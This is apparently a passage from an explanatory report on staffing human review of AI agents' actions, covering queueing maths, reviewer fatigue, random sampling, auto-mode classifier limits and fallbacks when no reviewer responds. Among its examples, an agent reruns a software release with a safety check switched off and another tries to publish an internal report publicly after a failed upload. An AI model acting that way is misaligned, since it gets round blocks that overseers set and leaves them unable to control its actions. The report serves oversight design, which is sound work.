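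The same applies to a company that lets a classifier approve its agents' routine actions. If the sample company's reviewers used to average 30 seconds across all 6,000 actions, that average would underestimate the time needed for each of the 300 that the classifier escalates. The company would have to time those 300 separately before deciding how many fewer reviewers it needs.

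## Working out whether there are enough reviewers

Each day, the sample company's four reviewers have 20 attentive hours between them, and its agents propose 6,000 actions. If a classifier approves the routine actions and escalates the other 5%, and each escalated action takes three minutes to review, the 300 escalated actions need 15 hours. Utilisation, the share of the reviewers' available time that escalated actions take up, is then 75%.

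A manager who sees five idle hours may want to escalate more actions or let one reviewer go. Either change would lengthen the wait for a verdict by more than you'd expect from adding up the hours, because items arrive unevenly and a reviewer can't use idle time at ten o'clock to handle a rush at eleven.

### Why reviewers need spare time

Call centres have the same staffing problem. The Technion lecture notes *Stochastic Markovian Service Station in Steady State* describe their standard tool, a 1917 formula called Erlang C. It assumes that items arrive at random and wait their turn in a single queue, and that none leave before being reviewed. It also assumes many short reviews and a few long ones, so if the average is three minutes, about 5% take longer than nine.

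The calculation starts with *a*, the number of reviewers the work would keep busy on average. This is the number of items arriving per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. If 300 items arrive over the team's five hours, that is one a minute, so *a* is 3. With four reviewers, the chance that an item has to wait is

*P = T ÷ (1 + a + a²/2 + a³/6 + T), where T = (a⁴/24) ÷ (1 − a/4)*

Here *T* is 13.5 and the other terms add up to 13, so *P* is 13.5/26.5, or 51%. The average wait, counting items that don't wait at all, is

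*Mean wait = P ÷ (items the team can finish per minute − items arriving per minute)*

The team can finish 1.33 items a minute, so the mean wait is 0.51/0.33, or about 1.5 minutes.

| Items per day | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Items that wait over 5 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 50% | 17% | 16 seconds | under 1% |
| 300 | 75% | 51% | 1.5 minutes | 10% |
| 340 | 85% | 69% | 3.4 minutes | 25% |
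| 360 | 90% | 79% | 5.9 minutes | 40% |
| 380 | 95% | 89% | 13 minutes | 64% |

If the number of items rises from 300 to 380 a day, the wait becomes almost nine times as long. The team can finish 400 items a day, so its spare capacity falls from 100 items to 20, and a backlog takes five times as long to clear. At 400 items a day, the queue would grow without limit. The company would reach 380 if the classifier escalated 6.3% of actions instead of 5%, which an update or a new kind of task could easily cause.

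These are long-run averages. At 95% utilisation, a queue takes longer than one shift to reach its full length, so a team would do better than 13 minutes if it started every morning with nothing waiting, but not if it carried over the previous day's backlog.

Larger teams can run at higher utilisation without long waits. By the same formula, the mean wait would be about a minute with 40 reviewers at 95% utilisation. An example in *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) has 1,029 servers that are busy 97% of the time, and only 26% of arrivals have to wait. So a 75% ceiling is sensible for four reviewers but would leave a team of a thousand with unnecessary idle time.

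### What makes the wait longer

Real review times may vary more than Erlang C assumes. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result for a single queue with random arrivals, in which the wait is proportional to (1 + *c*²)/2, where *c* is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their mean. This factor is 1 for the review times Erlang C assumes. If nine reviews in ten take one minute and the tenth takes 21, the average is still three minutes, but the factor is 2.5. Applied as an approximation to four reviewers, this factor would raise the wait from 1.5 minutes to about four at 300 items, and from 13 minutes to about 33 at 380.

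Returning items also add to the work. If a fifth of the 300 return once after changes, the team has 360 reviews to do, and the mean wait is about six minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which returning work cancels out the time AI saves. A task takes a person one hour by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses and that takes a long time to repair later. The AI route averages 51 minutes per task. But if a new task arrives every two hours on average, tasks wait about 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it, because a few long repairs delay the tasks behind them. The numbers are illustrative, and the AI route has the shorter wait once the team is busy enough.

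If one of the four reviewers is ill, reviewing 300 items takes all of the other three's time. Waits are also longer if each reviewer has a separate queue, perhaps because one handles databases and another handles payments, since one reviewer can then be idle while another has a backlog. At 75% utilisation, the mean wait is nine minutes with separate queues and 1.5 minutes with a shared one.

The assumption that requests arrive independently fails when they come in bursts. A faulty software package might make 20 agents ask for help at once. Even if all four reviewers were free, the last few requests would wait about 12 minutes. Agents that run overnight can also leave a backlog for the morning.

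Approval schemes limit the queue because an agent waiting for a verdict can't propose anything else. The company's 40 agents have 200 working hours between them in a five-hour day, and by the formula they would spend 85 of those hours queuing at 380 items. In practice they would propose fewer actions, so the company would see less finished work instead of an ever longer queue.

Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum's *Telephone Call Centers* describes such models as very valuable but fundamentally limited, and notes that the behaviour of customers and staff is closely tied to how the system performs. Reviewers, for instance, may speed up when they see a long queue, which keeps the wait short but lowers the catch rate.

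Bartolucci and Vivo argue that it can be rational for reviewers to let riskier drafts through unchecked when risky drafts become more common. Lijo's formula for how long to check a draft weighed the reviewer's time against the harm from a missed defect. Bartolucci and Vivo add the delay that each check imposes on the rest of the queue. In one of their examples, reviewers check any draft with at least an 11% chance of an error. When risky drafts become more common, the extra checking congests the queue, and the threshold rises to 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of an error would then go through unchecked, even though there are more errors to find. The example involved no real reviewers, so it shows only that careful people could have a reason to behave this way.

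Reid and colleagues recommend tracking not only the length of the queue but also how long reviewers spend on each item, how many they approve per hour and how often they overrule the system. A queue can be short because reviewers are spending too little time on each item.

### Reviewers who tire

The queue formula also treats a reviewer's seventieth item of the day like the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired, using 125 actions proposed by coding agents, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Turan had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. Software gave each action a risk score and escalated those above a threshold.

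The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, the chance of a catch falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a limit of 25, this happens at the 65th review. A dangerous action gets through if either the software or the tired reviewer approves it, so escalating more actions reduces the software's misses but increases the reviewer's.

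| Reviews before fatigue starts | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | If everything is escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a limit of 25, escalating everything lets through 57% of the dangerous actions, compared with 42% at the best escalation rate. These figures come from a simulation in which Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which is generous, since Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of planted commands even early in a session. Which actions count as dangerous is also debatable. When Turan had three AI personas label the same actions, the cautious one called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

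Escalating fewer actions helps because the software leaves out those that are mostly safe, which keeps the reviewer fresher for the rest. Fatigue alone would not produce this result. If the software picked actions at random, every extra review would still have at least a 20% chance of catching a dangerous one, so escalating everything would be best. The 64% figure also shouldn't be used as a guide for daily use, because two thirds of the actions Turan used were dangerous, while nearly all actions in real use are harmless.

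The model suggests that a team can have enough hours but too few people. At 300 items a day, each of the sample company's four reviewers handles 75. If they tired as Turan assumes, with a limit of 25, they would catch about 67% of the dangerous actions they saw. Six reviewers with 50 items each would catch 87%.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses a different curve, in which people improve as they warm up, then decline and level off. In one version, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% and later falls towards 70%. The software decides whether to send a person another case based partly on how many they have already handled. For the same amount of human work, it was more accurate than methods that assume people's accuracy stays constant. But the people were simulated and the task was classifying images. Neither model lets a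 reviewer recover during a session, so planners can't use either to estimate how much a break would help.

### Choosing which items people see

The reviewer hours a scheme needs depend heavily on how reliably the software reports low confidence when it is wrong. The first section's comparison of two systems with nearly equal accuracy comes from *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and verdicts below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician.

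*Reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers*

Chatrath and colleagues used half of the questions to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to test it. To pass, a system had to reach 76% reliability with 95% confidence. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted when it was wrong. The difference is 96 reviews per 1,000 questions, or almost five hours at three minutes each.

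Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, as no clinician reviewed anything in this test. They calculated that GPT-5.4 would still pass if reviewers were right at least 81% of the time, and Sonnet 5 if they were right at least 68% of the time. If rushed clinicians were right 75% of the time, only Sonnet 5 would pass. Reviewer accuracy also limits reliability, since sending every question to people who are right 90% of the time gives a reliability of 90%.

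The share of verdicts that need human review depends partly on which confidence thresholds a system makes available. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the reliability requirement sent every verdict to a person. Two other systems were equally accurate, but the one with the better confidence signal needed more review (62% against 34%) because its nearest usable threshold was much stricter than necessary. A company should therefore compare systems on its own tasks, at several reliability targets.

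A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust for how busy the reviewers are. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes sending a post to a person only if the expected benefit outweighs the delay to other posts. It estimates that delay from how many posts of the same type are already waiting. In simulations, this did better than rules that ignored the queue. The method assumes that human reviewers are always right, and on a busy day it lets more doubtful posts through without review. But that choice is explicit and a company can log it, which is better than having reviewers quietly lower their standards.

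The limit also has to apply over a short enough period. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a maximum number of cases per person for each batch, such as a working day, because a workload balanced over a month can still be uneven from day to day. A team that can handle 8,000 items in 20 working days, or 400 a day, is still overloaded on a day with 450.

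Risk alone may not be the best way to rank items. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on how much harm an error would do, whether a reviewer could do anything about it, and how long the review would take. A three-minute check of a file deletion may be worth more than three minutes spent on a riskier change that would take an hour to understand. In the paper's test, the proposed ranking and ranking by risk alone nearly tied on one measure, and the proposed ranking's advantage on another depended on assumptions about which kinds of error people can correct.

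### Ways to cut the load

If the hours still don't fit, the company has to reduce the work. The hours in this table are for the sample company, and the group sizes and review times are assumptions.

| Method | Review hours per day | Main cost | How failure shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read 150 plans, 5 minutes each | 12.5 | Misses errors made while carrying out a good plan | Damage in tasks whose plans a person approved |
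| Check 60 random actions, 3 minutes each | 3 | Nobody sees the other 99% | Often not at all, if faults are rare |
| Let software screen, and review the 300 actions it escalates | 15 | People never see what the software wrongly approves | Not in the queue, only in outside checks or accidents |
| Sort those 300 into 60 groups, 5 minutes per group | 5 | One bad item can hide among similar ones | Reviewers approve whole groups, and later checks find exceptions |
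| Run 30 agents instead of 40, and review 225 escalated actions | about 11 | A quarter of the agents' output | Unfinished work piles up |

Plan review misses many faults because they arise after a person has read the plan. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyses 95 failed runs, in which 37 of the original faults arose while the agent was setting up or planning the task and 34 while it was carrying out steps. Some of the 37 came from plans that the agent revised partway through, so reviewing the first plan could not have caught them.

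The same runs suggest that software screening could detect some errors. In 88% of those that contained evidence against the error before the failure, no agent acted on it, so a separate model that looked for such contradictions could have raised an alarm. An alarm isn't enough, though, because something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs and none of the responses removed the fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that every escalation identify what it has paused, so that the reviewer's verdict has an effect. It also cites an experiment in which escalating selected cases detected about 15% more bad actions than blanket oversight, with false alarms held at 1%.

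Screening can save a lot of time, as it did in the Swedish mammography trial, but its failures are the hardest to notice. If an update made the classifier worse at spotting dangerous deletions, it would send fewer of them to the reviewers, who would then have less to review.

Grouping works best when the items are identical, such as 15 agents' requests to install the same version of the same package. Software should then check that the commands match exactly, and the reviewer should open one or two at random. Grouping items that are only loosely similar encourages the kind of batch approval that Cigna's doctors practised.

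Running fewer agents is the simplest option and the most predictable. With 30 agents, the reviewers' utilisation falls to 56% and the mean wait to about 25 seconds. People notice the drop in output immediately, which makes the option unpopular but also makes the drop hard to hide.

Hiring also helps, but possibly not for long. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that hiring adds capacity linearly at best, while the work to review can grow at a compound rate. If the sample company's 300 escalations grew by 10% a month, four reviewers would reach capacity after three months, and a fifth would add a little over two months. The argument applies where output can grow freely, so a hospital with a stable caseload may well keep up.

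Most companies will probably have to get most of the saving from software screening, because the other methods either miss too much or give up too much work. People should also review a random sample of the actions the software approved, since no other method in the table would regularly show them what the software misses. Reviewing the sample also improves the software because, as Lykouris and Weng note, a system that learns only from the posts it sends to people gets no correction on the rest.

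### How large a random sample has to be

Suppose the reviewers check a random sample of actions and find no faults. The sample size needed to rule out a given fault rate with 95% confidence is

*Sample size = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − fault rate × catch rate)*

This is the formula for the veto drills with the catch rate added, because a reviewer can look at a fault and miss it. The table shows what it takes to rule out a fault rate of 1%.

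| Catch rate | Actions to check, with no fault found | Hours at 3 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | about 300 | 15 |
| 60% | about 500 | 25 |
| 13.6% | about 2,200 | 110 |
| 5% | about 6,000 | 300 |

If reviewers catch everything, 300 clean checks are enough. If they catch 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped planted commands, the company needs about 2,200 clean checks, which would take its whole team five and a half days. If they catch 5%, it needs to check as many actions as its agents propose in a day. Reviewers who spend three minutes on an action should do better than testers clicking through prompts, but nobody can tell how much a clean sample proves without measuring their catch rate.

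Ruling out a fault rate of 1% still leaves room for almost 60 faulty actions a day out of 6,000. If there were actually six, a sample of 300 from that day's actions would have about a 26% chance of including any of them. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks that find no faults if reviewers catch every fault, and about 22,000 if they catch 13.6% of them.

Sampled actions have already happened, so their reviews can wait until the queue is empty. The company could check 60 a day in three of its five spare hours and reach 300 in a working week. This barely delays urgent items, but it gives each reviewer 15 more items a day, which matters if they tire anything like Turan's simulated reviewer. The week's results can be combined only if the agents and the classifier stay the same, so the count should start again if either is updated during the week.

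A sample is more useful if it concentrates on the actions that could do the most harm. Suppose 200 of the 6,000 daily actions delete something. If the company drew all 300 of its checks from a week's deletions and perfect reviewers found no faults, it could rule out a 1% fault rate among deletions, or two wrong deletions a day. It would learn nothing about the other 5,800 daily actions, so some checks should still come from those.

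## What an AI system should do when nobody can review in time

A team with enough reviewers on average will still sometimes have nobody free. When the sample company's reviewers are busy 75% of the time, one escalated action in ten waits more than five minutes. A request made at three in the morning waits until somebody starts work. The company has to decide beforehand what an agent does while it waits.

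Suppose an agent is preparing a report overnight and runs out of disk space. It finds 4,000 customer files that nobody has opened for two years and asks to delete them, but no reviewer is on duty. It has roughly six options.

| Option | What the agent does | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | Leaves the request open until morning | The report is late |
| Do only the reversible part | Moves the files to a backup server | Storage costs money, and someone still has to decide |
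| Take a smaller step | Deletes only temporary files that it created itself | This may not free enough space |
| Use an agreed fallback | Switches to a spare disk, as its instructions provide | Someone must have set this up |
| Decline | Ends the task and records why | The company loses the work |
| Act and report | Deletes the files and tells the reviewers | Nobody can get the files back |

An agent can combine several of these, for example by moving the files, finishing the report and leaving the deletion for the morning. This suits many tasks, because the step that is hard to undo often comes last. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight, and that by morning they have code changes ready for people to review.

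### Silence and hurried approval

An agent should not treat an unanswered request as approval, because the reviewer may be asleep or may not have seen it. A veto window, in which an action goes ahead unless someone objects, is a partial exception because the company has agreed in advance to treat silence as approval. Even then, the agent should rely on silence only as far as the company's drills show that reviewers notice requests and object in time.

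A hurried click is weak evidence too. If *p* is the chance that an action is wrong and *q* is the reviewer's catch rate, then for a reviewer who approves every good action,

*Chance that an approved action is wrong = p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]*

If 1% of actions are wrong, an action approved by a reviewer who catches 90% of faults has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The chance is 0.87% if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of faults, as Anthropic's testers did.

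Software can also mistake something a user said earlier for consent. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that an early version of auto mode's classifier had let through. In most cases, the classifier had flagged the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, which doesn't clearly permit overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. When nobody is available to clarify an instruction, an agent should probably read it narrowly.

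### A rule for choosing

A simple rule compares three of the options. Let *V* be the benefit of the action, *H* the harm if it is wrong, and *D* the loss from delaying it for human review.

*Act now: V − pH*

*Ask first: V − D − p(1 − q)H*

*Hold off: 0*

Suppose an action is worth $500 but would do $100,000 of damage if it were wrong, and reviewing it would cost $20 in delay. This table shows the average value of each choice.

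| Chance the action is wrong | Act now | Ask a careful reviewer (*q* = 90%) | Ask a rushed reviewer (*q* = 13.6%) | Hold off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | $490 | $479 | $471 | $0 |
| 0.1% | $400 | $470 | $394 | $0 |
| 1% | −$500 | $380 | −$384 | $0 |
| 10% | −$9,500 | −$520 | −$8,160 | $0 |

With a 1% chance of error, the action is worthwhile if a careful reviewer is available, but the agent should wait if the only reviewer is rushed.

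At that error rate, asking for approval is better than acting alone if the reviewer catches more than 2% of faults, but it is better than holding off only if the reviewer catches more than 52%. A company that compares its approval prompts only with having no check can easily conclude that they are useful, so it should also compare them with not taking the action.

If each hour of delay costs $50, a six-hour wait from three in the morning until nine costs $300, and asking a careful reviewer is still worth $100 after subtracting that cost. Beyond eight hours, asking is no longer worthwhile, so an agent that expects a longer wait should drop the action or find another way to do the task.

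Finding another option often helps more than choosing among the three. Suppose that moving the files instead of deleting them lowers the benefit to $450, because storage costs money, but also lowers the harm from a mistake to $500, the cost of moving them back. At a 1% chance of error, moving the files without asking anyone is worth $445, more than the careful review. An agent that can't reach a reviewer should therefore look first for a version of the action that does less harm if it is wrong.

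### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that reviewers never block a good action. In the permission experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a full log of earlier steps stopped 67% of unsafe requests but refused 12% of harmless ones. With those figures and a 1% chance of error, asking is worth about $90, compared with $150 if reviewers approved every harmless request.

The chance of error is also uncertain. For a single action, the agent can use the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. An agent might be 90% sure that the chance of error is 0.1%, but think there is a 10% chance that it has misunderstood the task, which would raise the chance of error to 20%. The average is about 2.1%, which makes acting alone a bad choice, even though it would look like a good one at 0.1%.

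Averages don't show how much damage a repeated mistake can do. If all 40 of the sample company's agents misread an instruction in the same way, they could do $4 million of damage in one night. A limit on how many similar actions can go ahead without review would contain the damage, even when each action passes the rule.

An agent may also be wrong about its own reliability. If it estimates its chance of error, *p*, at 0.1% when the true figure is 1%, acting alone appears to gain $400 on average but actually loses $500. The company should estimate *p* from its records of similar actions and set the rule in software, so that an overconfident agent can't skip review. An agent with harmful goals would have an incentive to report a low *p*, which is another reason not to rely on its estimate.

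Finally, the harm may fall on someone else. A user who says "cancel my job" can accept a risk to their own work, but can't accept the risk that the agent will cancel a colleague's job by mistake. *H* has to include harm to everyone affected, and for some harms, such as a death or a leak of medical records, no sum of money makes the trade acceptable.

### What developers tell their systems

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and Claude is trained partly on it. It says that Claude shouldn't take actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm", even if someone asks it to. It also says that checking in unnecessarily during simple tasks is a fault, and that being too cautious is as real a risk as being too harmful.

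Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that Claude can lose a lot of time waiting for a person during long autonomous tasks. It asks Claude to look for ways to lose less time, such as putting the question to someone, making choices that are clear and reversible, and getting on with other work in the meantime. It also asks Claude to take particular care just before a destructive action, because that is when waiting is most likely to be worth the lost time.

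Anthropic wants Claude to comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to pause or stop, and to voice any disagreement instead of working around the request. Anthropic reasons that doing nothing is rarely harmful and that people need to be able to stop the system. Claude should doubt unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic, but can be less wary if they ask for more caution. This difference makes sense for any agent, since a forged order to stop usually causes some delay, while a forged approval can cause the full *H*.

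OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026. The new version is meant to help models use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section on human oversight requires models to remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring or shutdown. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

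An earlier version of OpenAI (2025) asked models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, to ask questions where appropriate, and to stay within agreed bounds. Those bounds had to include a shutdown timer, after which the agent would stop unless a person renewed its permission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An unanswered request is often a difficult case, because the agent has to weigh the real drawbacks of delay against a small chance of serious harm.

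Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. KIberblick quotes OpenAI as writing that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A company that uses these models should therefore also enforce its most important limits in software.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes software that sits between agents and their tools and either allows each action, blocks it, removes the unsafe part, or pauses it for a person to review. The paper recommends sending a case to a person when the risk is significant or the consequences are hard to reverse. In each of three test scenarios, agents proposed dozens of actions outside their permissions, and the software let none of them through.

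The test gives no evidence about slow reviewers, because a script approved every request that should have gone to a person. One supply chain management scenario averaged 9.3 such requests per run. At three minutes each, a real reviewer would have needed about 28 minutes per run. Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no widely adopted protocol for human checkpoints. They want one that defines how work pauses, what the reviewer sees, how the software records the decision and how work resumes. Such a protocol should also define what happens if no decision comes.

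### When auto mode stops trying

When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent keeps working. It gets the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way, not to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the run instead.

If the agent can continue after a block, a mistaken block does little harm. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach the limit of 20 blocks through wrong blocks alone. Three wrong blocks in a row would be extremely rare unless the agent kept trying much the same thing, so three consecutive blocks are a good reason to involve a person.

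The limit gives less protection against an agent that keeps trying dangerous actions. At the classifier's 17% miss rate, an agent that made three different dangerous attempts would get at least one through 43% of the time, if misses were independent. A limit of one block would be safer but would interrupt people far more often. Once the limit is reached, the user has to judge the next prompts well. A warning that the classifier has just blocked three actions should make them check more carefully, but Anthropic hasn't published how often users catch dangerous actions in this situation.

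An alternative the agent finds for itself can be worse than the original action. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. In another case from Anthropic's log, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing new software, so the agent tried again with the check switched off. Agreeing on a fallback in advance leaves the agent less room to improvise.

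Auto mode also has a "hard deny" list of actions that its classifier should never approve, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address. Companies can add their own rules. Nobody can permit these actions with a quick click inside auto mode, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Such a strict block is sensible where *H* is very large and hard to estimate.

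### Fallbacks in cars and stock markets

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, governs cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane without the driver's constant attention. When such a car meets a situation it can't handle, it signals the driver to take over and makes the warning stronger within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the first signal. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than four metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin this manoeuvre immediately.

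At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 360 metres during those ten seconds, and another 160 or so while braking. The system must remain able to drive safely for that whole distance after requesting help. If a problem is foreseeable, such as the end of the road it can handle, the system must request help early enough to stop before reaching that point. Similarly, an agent with a six o'clock deadline and a fallback that takes an hour should request help well before five.

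Stock exchanges halt trading automatically in a crash, which gives people time to think afterwards. Under rules in force since 2013, US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except near the end of the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Nobody has to judge whether a particular crash deserves a halt, so the rules work even if everybody is confused. They halted trading four times in March 2020.

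| | Automated driving | US stock exchanges | Claude Code's auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers it | The car can't continue safely | The index falls 7% | Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session |
| Time for a person to answer first | Usually at least 10 seconds | None | None |
| What happens | The car slows down and stops | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Manual approval returns, or the run ends if no user is present |
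| How activity resumes | A person takes over | Trading reopens after the pause | The user approves actions |

In all three cases, people chose the trigger and the response in advance, when they had time to discuss them. The driving rule also doesn't depend on a good human response. Some pilots in the collision-avoidance data never reacted to their alerts, but if a driver didn't react, the car would still stop.

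Stopping is not always safe, though. A stationary car in a motorway lane can cause a crash, so even a "minimum risk" manoeuvre carries some risk. A trading halt leaves investors unable to sell. China introduced halts at falls of 5% and 7% in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after critics argued that investors were rushing to sell before a halt. A known limit could cause a similar rush in an AI system. If agents lose their permissions at midnight, for example, a badly designed agent might hurry through its riskiest actions at 11:55 pm.

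### When waiting does harm

The decision rule gives holding off a value of zero, but in an emergency holding off does harm. Suppose that at three in the morning an AI security agent finds signs that an attacker is encrypting a company's files, and the engineer on call needs an hour to respond. If the attack is real, the delay will cost $200,000. Disconnecting the affected server would stop the attack from spreading, but it would cost $5,000 in lost sales whether or not the attack is real.

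If alarms like this are real 30% of the time, waiting costs $60,000 on average, so the agent should disconnect the server and phone the engineer. Disconnecting is cheaper as long as more than one alarm in 40 is real. The emergency justifies only the least harmful action that stops the damage, so the agent should not wipe the server. Wiping might also stop the attack, but it would destroy data and evidence, and the engineer can decide whether to do it once the server is offline.

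The same reasoning applies to a hospital patient whose blood pressure is falling. An AI monitor can sound an alarm and call the emergency team immediately, because a false alarm takes up a few minutes of staff time, although too many would lead staff to ignore the alarm. Changing a drug dose without a clinician is much riskier, because the monitor may have misread a loose sensor or a nurse may already have begun treatment.

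Anthropic's view that doing nothing is rarely harmful fits a coding agent better than a system that is already controlling something. If an AI system runs a pump that delivers a drug to keep a patient's blood pressure up, switching off the pump could kill the patient. A better fallback might be to continue at the last dose a clinician approved and sound the alarm. Designers have to work out the safe fallback for each system, and it may change during a task. An agent halfway through moving a database may do less damage by finishing or undoing the move than by stopping.

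### Whether to run the system at all

People disagree about what to do when a system will regularly have to act without a proper review. Some would give it emergency powers, authorised in advance. Medicine already does this with implanted defibrillators, which shock a patient's heart without a doctor's approval at the time, because waiting for it could be fatal. The patient and doctor agree to this beforehand, and the device can do very little else.

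An AI agent's emergency powers are harder to keep that narrow. Somebody has to describe the emergency in advance, and an attacker who learns the description can fake the emergency. If a security agent disconnects any server that shows certain signs, an intruder could fake those signs and make the agent take the whole company offline. The company can limit the damage by capping how many servers the agent may disconnect in an hour and by having the power expire unless a person renews it. These limits can't remove the problem, because a real attack may involve more servers than the cap allows.

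Others would replace the reviewer with an automated check. With auto mode's 89% catch rate and almost no delay, the $500 action is worth $390, slightly more than with the careful reviewer. An automated check is also available at night. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, its classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

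The main objection is that software can't supply a fact that only a person knows. If a user's instruction is ambiguous, a second model can guess what they meant, but it may well guess the same way as the first. The early classifier's mistakes about consent were of this kind. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. An automated check is probably the best available substitute for human review when judging whether a command is dangerous, but it is a poor way to judge whether the user wanted it.

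The most restrictive position is not to deploy a system where people can't review it. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (February 2025), Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli argue that the more control people give an agent, the greater the risks to people. They favour systems that keep some human control. In one of their examples, from 1980, American warning computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. If the computers had been able to respond by themselves, people might not have had the chance to catch the error.

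This argument is strongest where harm could be enormous and nobody can estimate *p* well. It also gives companies a reason to create time for review, since a developer who can't deploy without it will look harder for ways to slow the system down or make its actions reversible than one who has already deployed.

But refusing to deploy a system can also hurt people. On a hospital ward where one nurse looks after 30 patients at night, a patient may get worse without anyone noticing if there is no AI monitor. A ban that applies only where human review is impossible would also allow schemes where review is feasible but does little good, as with the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands. The argument by Mitchell and colleagues is about full autonomy, so it doesn't settle whether an agent with narrow permissions may take small, reversible steps overnight.

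On balance, refusing to deploy seems right for actions that are serious, irreversible and able to wait. Few companies need an agent that can delete their only copy of customer records when nobody is available to review the deletion. Where waiting does harm, a narrow emergency power with an automated check is easier to defend, provided the company has tested both the power and the check. For everything else, making the action reversible usually avoids the dispute.

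### Writing the fallback down

The company can write its choice for each kind of action into the software that handles requests. Part of the sample company's list might look like this.

| Request | Wait for an answer | If nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete old customer files | 10 minutes | Move them to backup storage and continue |
| Send a file outside the company | No limit | Save a draft and don't send it |
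| Change the live payment system | No limit | Test the change on a copy and leave the live system alone |
| Disconnect a server that seems to be under attack | 1 minute | Disconnect it and phone the engineer on call |

The waiting times are guesses, and the company would have to adjust them using its own costs and drills. Only the last request goes ahead in full without an answer, because it is the only one where waiting is likely to do more harm than a mistaken action.

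Fallbacks postpone some of the review but don't remove it. If each of the 40 agents leaves one question overnight, and each question takes three minutes to answer, the four reviewers will spend the first half hour of the day on them, or two hours in total. The company has to include those two hours in its 20-hour budget. It should also count how often agents use a fallback. If a quarter of requests end that way, the fallback has become part of the normal procedure, and the company needs more reviewers or fewer agents.

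Backup storage also fills up eventually. Deleting any file that has been there for 30 days without an objection would treat silence as consent, so a person still has to decide what to delete, though they now have a month to find the time.

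## Testing whether review in use is real

A fallback covers requests that nobody answers, but a reviewer who answers every request on time may still not be reading them, and the approval log can look the same either way. A company can learn more by timing its reviewers, planting faults for them to catch, having someone else repeat some reviews, and asking reviewers to explain past decisions, though each of these checks can mislead when used alone.

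### Four hundred approvals in a shift

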